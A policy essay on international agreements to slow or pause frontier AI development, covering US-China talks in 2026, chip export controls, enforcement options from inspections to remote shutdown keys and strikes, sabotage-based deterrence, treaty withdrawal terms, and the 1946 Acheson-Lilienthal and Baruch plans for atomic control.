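In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They did not trust each other much. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

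The two governments took more definite steps when Xi visited Washington in September, agreeing to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet by November, and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

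Chinese negotiators had run short of time in September and left the details for November. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three topics for that round:

- which risks count as major, and what behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report one;
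- how to bring more countries into the discussion.

It is not entirely clear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but he had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but neither government's account of that meeting describes a separate session of the dialogue. Neither side has published a testing method, a list of reportable incidents or a date for the next round.

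After the summit, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said a day later that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

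ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the US-China dialogue involves no commitment to slow down AI development. A pause would need an agreed threshold, inspectors with access to data centres in both countries, and a response to violations, and the two governments have not announced talks on any of these. An incident channel deals with accidents after they have happened, and works only if the country that had the accident chooses to use it.

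The channel could still be a useful test of whether the two governments could agree on a pause. To make it work, officials would have to define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting it and decide how to respond to a country that failed to report one. A pause would raise larger versions of these problems. If the two governments cannot agree on how quickly a country must report an escaped model, they are unlikely to agree on who may inspect its chips.

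### What the two governments want

The White House openly opposes a slowdown. On the eve of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails in Shenzhen, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using.

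The administration also objects to new institutions. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that American officials would press the other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. An exclusive consortium would be far more powerful than any of those bodies.

China's official statements are more favorable to international control. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But he did not propose a limit on AI's capabilities or the speed of its progress. So Trump may be roughly right that neither government wants such a limit now, although Chinese officials do not describe themselves as opposed to guardrails.

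China prefers to work through the United Nations and a body of its own. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and presented it mainly as a way to share the technology and coordinate rules. At a press conference in September 2026, a foreign reporter said China had recently founded an international organisation for AI cooperation, and asked whether it had now moved towards the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and alerts between particular countries. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)).

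Chinese officials also object to groups that leave China out. In November a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. The spokeswoman answered that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, as 曾 (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Forethought's project would be such a circle, since its founders would be the United States and eight of its allies. China could join later, but by then the founders would have written the rules and divided the votes.

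### The bargain, and what chip controls do to it

Under a pause, the United States would give up its best chance of a decisive lead. It would have to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, and its companies would lose much of the return they expect on enormous investments. In exchange, Americans would be safer from an accident in a Chinese laboratory, and the government could worry less about a stolen model suddenly eliminating its lead.

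In a pause, China would give up the chance to overtake the United States, but the gap would stop growing. The appeal depends on what Chinese leaders expect. If they think they are losing, a pause would protect them. They would rather wait and negotiate from a stronger position if they think Chinese chips will be as good as American ones in five years. Like a trailing company, they would also prefer a fixed ceiling to an equal limit on the speed of development.

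An agreement could protect the United States better than China because the United States has more compute. Suppose it has five times as much, as the 2025 figures suggest, and each country could secretly divert the same fraction of its compute to a forbidden project. A project that took China ten months would take the United States two. If inspectors and governments together needed three months to detect a violation and respond, they could stop the Chinese project but would be too late to stop the American one. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to demand much closer monitoring in the United States, or the shutdown of part of its capacity. American negotiators would probably struggle to win domestic support for either demand.

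The United States could offer to relax its export controls in return. China wants better chips, and the United States and its allies can supply them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, extending them to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these rented chips completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

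Other evidence suggests that the leverage is weaker. The best chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them because they are trying to build up their own supply. An offer of more H200s would win few concessions from a government that believes it can do without them. If Bessent is right that China's chips are "probably many years behind", the export controls will remain a strong bargaining tool for some time, but they will weaken as Chinese chips improve, so there is a case for using them early.

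Chip controls also give China a reason to refuse. A Chinese official could fairly doubt that a proposed limit on AI is a safety measure when the country proposing it withholds chips to stay ahead. So far the two governments have kept talking despite the controls, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new restrictions. But the promises made there required neither side to give up much, so the meeting is weak evidence that China would accept a more demanding limit under the same conditions.

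Selling chips to China as a concession is also risky because they stay useful for years. If the agreement collapsed, China would be closer to the frontier than before. Rented computing power would be safer, because the supplier can identify the customer and cut off access the same day. The United States could therefore restore some of the access it has just restricted, in monitored data centres, and increase the amount after each period of verified compliance. China would reasonably worry that a later president might cut it off again, since the Commerce Department can change the rules very quickly. Small steps would at least limit what either side could lose at one time.

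Amodei argued for strict export controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), well before he called for pacing, and he still wants democracies to keep their advantage in chips while they try to reach an agreement with China. On this view, the controls give the leading companies room to slow down safely. Keeping the advantage and reaching an agreement are compatible aims at first, but they conflict later because China will eventually want something in return for complying, and better access to chips is the most obvious offer.

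### Whether democracies could slow down without China

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, keep its rivals from getting the best chips, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. The second of his 2026 steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries, could begin without China signing an agreement.

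The time this would gain depends on how fast China advances in the meantime. The table shows how long China would take to catch up if the coalition started seven months ahead, with each pace given as a share of the coalition's normal pace.

| Coalition's pace | China at full pace | China at three-quarters pace | China at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| One quarter | 9 months | 14 months | 28 months |
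| One half | 14 months | 28 months | Never |

If China advances at full pace, the coalition gains only seven extra months for safety work, however it spreads them. It can stop for seven months, or go at half speed for fourteen, making seven months' progress. If chip controls hold China to three-quarters pace, the coalition can go at half speed for 28 months and gain fourteen extra months, which is within the year or two that Amodei hopes for. China might also slow down without newer American models to learn from. But a single theft of a model's weights could erase the lead.

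By the end, the coalition would have used up its lead and would have to race again or reach an agreement with China, which would have spent those years outside it. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, made a more basic objection to Amodei's earlier plan, which is that a coalition trying to build superintelligence first is still racing to build something nobody knows how to control. Besides China's absence, another obstacle is that the coalition's leading member currently opposes a slowdown.

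A coalition of democracies would be easier to start than a global agreement, and it could probably sustain a slowdown for some months. It would need China's participation to sustain a pause of several years.

### The British proposal

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and seek common global principles and standards (B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026)). He has presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026)). On 30 November he warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

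EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the aims of the proposed Manchester Compact. Independent checks would go further than anything the American and Chinese governments have agreed with each other. But a country could meet all these aims without slowing its companies' AI development.

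The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Saudi Arabia, which makes it a better forum for this than a club of democracies. Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands takes part mainly through the European Union. The G20 works by consensus and cannot make binding law, so a single large member can block a text or ignore it later. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the effort needs both the United States and China. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles.

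Britain has also decided to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). This avoids restraining only British companies, but it means Britain will be asking others to accept rules it has not yet adopted.

### Open models and states that stay outside

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough chips can run the model and train it further. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models. A pause could not recall the copies that people in every country would already have, so a secret project could start from a fairly advanced model instead of from nothing.

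An agreement could forbid developers to publish the weights of new models above a certain level of capability. The leading American companies would lose little, because they mostly sell access to models whose weights they keep secret. Chinese companies use free releases to win users and influence abroad, so they would lose more, and China would probably want something in return. If the ban came into force only after months of negotiation, developers might hurry to publish their best models first.

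Open models also weaken one of the main reasons to join a consortium, which is access to its models. That access is worth little to a country that can download a nearly equivalent model for free. It would become more valuable during a slowdown, as the consortium's models pulled ahead of the last open models released, but in a full pause they would not pull ahead.

Access to a model is worth less if another government can withdraw it. In June, Washington cut off access to Anthropic's model Fable. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that this caused a major panic among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their own governments to act. Some of those governments may now want a guaranteed place in an international project. Others may decide to build their own models, which would increase the number of states an agreement has to include.

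Most countries could stay outside without doing much damage, because they do not have the chips for frontier training. States that host very large data centres, such as the Gulf states, are a greater concern. A company that had to stop work in California could try to rent capacity there, and its staff could follow.

Members could make frontier training at data centers in other countries difficult without the host country's consent. American companies own or supply many of these data centers, so the United States could forbid those companies to support frontier training anywhere. Members could also stop sending new chips to any country that refused inspections. Chips already there would keep working for years, which is one reason to negotiate with host countries before the next large sites open. An embargo would need China's cooperation. Chinese chips are not yet good enough to replace Nvidia's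 one for one, but if China stayed outside the agreement, it could sell them in large numbers to any other country outside it.

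## Responding to violations and ending the restrictions

A chip embargo is only one way members could respond to a country that breaks the rules. The table lists the main responses in order of severity. It covers only violations by governments, since a government can deal with its own companies through its courts.

| Response | Who decides | How soon it works | Cost to the enforcer | Would a nuclear-armed violator believe the threat? |
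|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private challenge | Any member | Days | Almost none, though it may expose a source | Yes, but it has little to fear |
| Special inspection | The agreement's council | Days for access, weeks for a finding | Low | Yes, unless it can veto the inspection |
| Loss of the consortium's results | The consortium | The same day | Low | Yes, but it may have good models of its own |
| Denial of chips | The United States and other chipmaking states | Months or years | Lost sales | Yes, since the United States already does this to China |
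| Trade sanctions | Each government, or the UN Security Council | Months or years | High, against a large economy | Partly, because it knows what they cost |
| Switching off data centres remotely | Whoever holds the keys | Minutes to months, depending on the design | Harm to ordinary users, and probably retaliation in kind | Yes, unless it has found a way around the lock |
| Sabotage | One government, in secret | Days, after long preparation | Secret methods become known; risk of retaliation | Yes, but it may expect to recover |
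| Force | One government or a coalition | Hours or days, once forces are in place | Casualties and a risk of nuclear war | Doubtful |

The mild responses are credible because those imposing them would lose little, but they would do little to deter a government that expects a decisive advantage from cheating. A private challenge lets a government clear up a misunderstanding, but it also gives a violator time to move its chips. Cutting off access to the consortium's results would hurt a country that depended on them, but the United States and China have their own models. Refusing to sell chips would take years to weaken a violator that already has plenty.

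Sanctions are slow too. The UN first imposed them over Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran agreed to substantial limits in July 2015. The Security Council could not act against the United States or China, because each can veto its decisions. The veto also divided the Americans and the Soviets in their 1946 talks on atomic energy.

Force is quick, but a government would use it against a nuclear power only if it greatly feared letting the violator's project continue. Suppose a strike would halve the chance that the project causes an AI catastrophe but carries a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war, which the attacker considers equally bad. The strike makes sense for a government that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, since it would reduce that chance by five percentage points, but not for one that puts it at 4%, since the reduction would be only two points. A violator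 can judge fairly well which kind of government it faces from what that government's leaders say about AI.

### What the MIRI draft allows

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that suspects another of cheating notifies it and the Executive Council. The suspected country must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

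Except in an emergency, governments must try milder measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, before taking a Protective Action. A government that takes one must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. It may not use the action to gain territory or overthrow another government. The other members, including the target if it has signed, promise not to retaliate.

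Because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could block any penalty against itself, including sanctions. But any member with credible evidence may take a Protective Action, such as an airstrike, without the Council's approval, and the Council reviews it afterwards. It would be safer to exclude the accused country from votes on the intermediate penalties, so that other members could try those penalties before using force.

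Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. These cases show that governments will attack a weaker country's weapons programme, but they provide little evidence about whether an American president would bomb a data centre in China, or whether China would keep a promise not to respond.

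### From violation to response

Suppose a government secretly starts a forbidden training run on 10,000 H100s. The dates below combine the MIRI draft's deadlines with guesses about everything else.

| Event | Day | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training begins | 0 | |
| Another government becomes suspicious | 60 | An informant and satellite images point to the same building |
| It challenges the violator privately | 70 | Its agencies take ten days to check |
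| The violator must explain | 75 | MIRI's five-day limit |
| The Council approves an inspection | 85 | Ten days of debate |
| Inspectors enter | 86 | MIRI's 24-hour limit |
| Inspectors confirm the violation | 100 | Two weeks of work |
| Governments agree on a response | 121 | Three weeks of debate |
| Force or a remote shutdown stops the cluster | 128 | One week to prepare |
| Or: sanctions begin to hurt | 301 | About six months after the decision |

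Breakout time depends on how much training and further work a violator needs to gain a decisive advantage. This example assumes the violator must train a model that would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, then spend 90 days using it to pull further ahead. At the speed assumed earlier for hidden clusters, 10,000 H100s would take 868 days to train the model, so breakout time would be 958 days. Better methods would shorten it by reducing the compute needed for training.

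| Training begins | 1.5-fold yearly gains | Threefold yearly gains | Sixfold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 958 days | 958 days | 958 days |
| In one year | 669 days | 379 days | 235 days |
| In two years | 476 days | 186 days | 114 days |

Stopping the cluster on day 128 would be soon enough in every case except sixfold gains after two years. Sanctions would be too late in that case and in two others. Stopping the cluster might still fail at the threefold rate after two years, because training would end on day 96 and the violator could have copied the model to another building by day 128.

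*Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing Koopmanschap and Barten's work on hidden chips, suggests that every pause policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run too small for anyone to police. *AI breakout time* argues that each better model speeds up work on the next, so if a pause begins at a higher level of capability, a violator has less progress left to make and makes it faster. An agreement made in 2027 would therefore leave less time to respond than one made in 2025 would have.

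The timetable also assumes that the violator lets the inspectors in and cannot veto them. A government might instead expel them and train openly. With 500,000 declared H100s, it could finish the same training in 17 days using today's methods. The violation would not need to be detected, but the training would finish before a three-week debate ended.

### Shared shut-off keys

Hardware controls on chips could work faster than a council. If chips run on expiring licences, other members can stop a violator by refusing to renew its licences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this as a mutual veto, because each group of states could disable much of the others' AI compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a narrower control, in which several parties would each have to give a cryptographic signature before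 a frontier training run could begin. Scher and colleagues mention cruder options that they left out of their draft, such as killswitches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if their owner left the agreement.

Locks that could withstand a determined government are still years away, and how quickly they stopped a violator would depend on how long each licence lasted. With a three-month licence, a violator that had just renewed could keep training for almost three months. A daily licence would stop it within a day, but a broken connection or a diplomatic quarrel could also stop a country's data centres overnight.

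A member might withhold licences to win a trade dispute, or at the start of a war. Suppose nine members each hold a key that can shut down the others, and each has a 2% chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 17%. Requiring any three to act together would reduce the chance of misuse to below 0.1% if members decided independently, but allies would not. A violator with enough allies could also avoid a shutdown under this rule. If only the United States and China held keys, no such compromise would be possible, because either each could act alone or both would have to agree.

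*International Security Applications* suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could keep a chip running. Disabling it would then require all of them to agree, so no single state could misuse that power, but a violator among them could license its own chips. A more promising safeguard in the paper is to always let small clusters run whatever their owners like, and larger ones run existing models that the authorities have confirmed to be safe. Someone who misused a key could then stop frontier training but not a hospital's software.

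A hidden flaw in the lock would be worse, because a state that secretly found it could free its own chips and then refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving everyone else's chips locked. Partly for this reason, the paper predicts that an agreement based on verification alone would be more stable, since each side could drop its own restraint as soon as it caught the other cheating. However, that would restart the race. If the purpose is to prevent one, members would do better to keep the locks as a second line of defence and have inspectors watch for chips that train without permission.

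### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Even without an agreement, governments may threaten each other's AI projects. In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence. Each would threaten to disrupt its rivals' projects, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and finally by strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. To make the standoff more stable, they recommended that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what goes on inside them.

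MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that a state would disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that such threats slow both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does. If MAIM worked, it would produce a slowdown without a treaty.

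Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, including a red line that the other side can monitor. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. But automation happens gradually. Claude has done a growing share of Anthropic's coding, for example, and it would be hard to name a day when that share justified an attack. MIRI adds that threats could force a rival to accept inspections only if the threatening state could already see what the rival was doing.

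Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can be vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks it would answer with nuclear weapons, and nobody has taken down its power grid. This is a fair point about blackouts, which are easy to see, but a rival's research is much harder to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate this difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that stability requires both sides to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage.

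Researchers also disagree about how quickly automated research would lead to superintelligence. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks AI systems could plausibly make this transition too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and his colleague Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two countries are only months apart.

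Sabotage might also achieve too little. Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and an AI developer can restart training from a saved copy of the model. In war games that Abecassis took part in, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, but both carried on more slowly. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, the American research institute, argue that even if sabotage would work, a country may as well defy the threat, because at worst it loses the programme it would have given up by obeying.

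Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a rival completely. It slows the rival, makes it spend money on protection, and reveals how determined it is. That may be enough for a slowdown but not for a pause, which requires the project to stop. A stronger threat would have to cover things other than AI, which would increase the risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if countries learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, and argues that this would be dangerously unstable.

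MIRI proposes drawing the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which others can observe. A treaty with a compute limit and inspectors would draw a similar line, so deterrence makes more sense as support for an agreement than as a substitute for one.

Two other proposals from RAND rely less on threats of attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing the United States to withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without restricting the pace of AI progress. Such preparations could still help a pause, because a rival that cheated would gain less from a breakthrough and need longer to turn a better model into a decisive advantage.

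### Withdrawal and the end of the agreement

If an agreement allows withdrawal, a government can escape its restrictions without violating them. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and left in 2003. The sanctions that followed its 2006 nuclear test did not stop its programme.

The MIRI draft's withdrawal terms are meant to prevent this. A member could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but only with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. A small state might accept these terms, but the United States or China would probably leave to use its chips, and it is hard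 to see who could take them away.

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) examines how such an agreement should end. None of the treaties Finke surveyed defines what success would bring the whole treaty to an end. Their exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave early. An AI agreement needs such a definition because its members would be giving up large benefits and may have signed for different reasons. One may fear AI that escapes human control, another a rival's weapons, and a third mass unemployment, so they would find it hard to agree that the danger had passed.

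Finke distinguishes a termination condition, which ends the agreement, from a relaxation condition, which only raises the compute limit. A good condition should track the actual danger, even though companies will try to satisfy it on paper and opponents of AI may try to prevent anyone from satisfying it. It should also be easy to confirm, leave governments some freedom, and have worked in earlier treaties. No condition does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to confirm but has no connection with the danger. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is much more closely related to the danger but harder to judge. An absence of accidents could mislead because the models in use during the pause would be weaker than later ones. Someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could also cause accidents deliberately.

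Finke therefore recommends deciding later on the conditions for relaxing the limits. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out those conditions. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Four months is roughly the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to react if a country outside the agreement began building one. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

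This would be easier to sign than the MIRI draft but much easier to leave. A country that already has 500,000 chips wouldn't need to build anything and could finish a frontier training run less than three weeks after its notice expired, so the other members would have little more than the four-month notice period to change its mind. Finke's agreement also ends unless its members renew it, which favours the most impatient member. The MIRI agreement continues by default, which suits a pause better but gives an impatient government more reason to cheat or leave.

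Scher and colleagues expect to need decades, and suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A globally monitored project is ready to continue development with due caution.

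Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the restrictions. An agreement could end badly before then. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to choose between letting a secret project succeed and abandoning the agreement so that they can build superintelligence themselves.

### What builds up during a pause

During a pause on training, factories may keep producing chips and researchers may keep finding better methods, both of which make training more powerful. If governments lifted the limits all at once, developers could immediately use several years' worth of new chips and methods. Finke warns that companies expecting an agreement to expire would spend the last part of it preparing, and that governments might have to extend the restrictions to cover those preparations.

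The table shows how much more effective training could become over a five-year pause. The assumed baseline for comparison is an ordinary year in which available compute doubles and methods improve sixfold, for a combined factor of 12.

| Yearly gains from better methods during the pause | No new chips | Compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 8 times (10 months of ordinary progress) | 243 times (2.2 years) |
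| Threefold | 243 times (2.2 years) | 7,776 times (3.6 years) |
| Sixfold | 7,776 times (3.6 years) | 248,832 times (5 years) |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the pause would only have postponed five years of progress, which would then arrive all at once. If chip production continued, more than two years of progress would arrive at once even with a fairly effective research ban. Safety researchers would have had five years to prepare, but with models much weaker than the ones about to appear. Limiting new chips would reduce the jump and lengthen breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected dismantling because people would lose the safe uses of existing models.

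Governments could instead release the progress gradually. Finke envisages a series of increases in the compute limit, each with its own condition. Suppose the limit allowed a threefold increase every six months, counting better methods as well as compute. Working through the 243-fold increase in the top right-hand cell would take five years, because chips and methods would keep improving in the meantime. Each step would be small enough to study before the next, and members could stop if something went wrong.

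An exclusive consortium could take each step first. Its laboratory would train a model at the new level while everyone else stayed at the old one, and an outside inspectorate would test the result. If the model proved safe, other developers could move up to that level and the consortium could prepare the next step. If five competing companies took each step instead, each would have a reason to hurry, and a dangerous discovery could leak from any of them.

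The main difficulty is that the laboratory would always be one step ahead, giving its host and any company that ran it experience that other members lacked. If the agreement named certain countries as essential to the project, any of them could also keep the restrictions in place indefinitely by refusing to take part. Before the pause began, members would have to settle who could work in the laboratory and use its models, since a country shut out at the first step would have a strong reason to withdraw.

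## The plan to place atomic energy under an international authority

The closest precedent for an exclusive consortium is a 1946 proposal by the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs. It proposed that an international body take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy and that everyone else give them up. Like MAGIC, this body would have done its own research.

Five consultants to the State Department designed the plan: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. After about seven weeks of work, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which explains why they rejected a simple ban with inspectors. People usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson,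 the official whose committee appointed the consultants.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system under which a country would promise not to build bombs but could still mine uranium, enrich it and run reactors. Most of the steps needed to produce nuclear electricity are also needed to make a bomb, so inspectors would have to establish what the owner of a lawful plant meant to do with its product.

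Inspection would also require many people. By one estimate, guarding a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers, would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check individuals as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

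The Acheson-Lilienthal Report objected to letting countries keep their own enrichment plants and reactors, mainly for political reasons. Countries would go on competing, and each would suspect the others of cheating, which would itself be a reason to start a secret programme.

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that made bomb material in dangerous amounts. Nobody else could do research on atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine for any purpose would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would no longer have to prove intent. The case for banning all frontier training outside a consortium rests on the same reasoning.

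States and companies would keep the safe activities, which included nearly all other research. They could make radioactive tracers for medicine, run small research reactors and eventually generate power with "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with a substance that made it unsuitable for bombs. The Authority would lease them the fuel. Its engineers would visit to give technical advice and would see what was going on.

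The line between safe and dangerous soon came into doubt. Less than two weeks after the government published the plan, General Leslie Groves had already called leading scientists together to reassess how much safety denaturing gave, according to the State Department's press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) states that denaturing of this kind is not technically possible. The consultants had expected the line to move and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it, which was one of their better reasons for giving it researchers. But they also expected about half of all atomic power to come from the "safe" reactors. If countries had built those reactors before the line moved, the Authority would have had to ask for them back.

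The consultants thought United Nations guards could offer only token resistance if a government seized the Authority's plants. The Authority would therefore spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no great advantage over rivals with similar plants on theirs. The American delegate to the UN later estimated that a seized plant might yield a bomb in 12 months, or sooner with secret preparation. Spreading AI data centres among countries would give much less warning, since a host that seized one of the largest could finish a frontier training run within weeks.

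### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority and its monopoly on explosives research but added a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Arguing that "the bomb does not wait upon debate," he also insisted that no great power should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself.

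Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control and punishment was working. The consultants had already proposed letting it keep its bombs during the transition, without saying for how long. Baruch added the punishments and made giving up the bombs depend on them.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Gromyko (1946), replied with the opposite order, proposing in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* to ban atomic weapons first. The details of the Soviet plan in the table come from Zaidi and Dafoe.

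| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Uranium mining | The Authority does it | The Authority controls supplies, with a larger role for private companies | States keep it |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once controls and punishments work | Destroyed within three months |
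| Response to violations | Other states see the warning and decide | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National law, and the Security Council with its veto |

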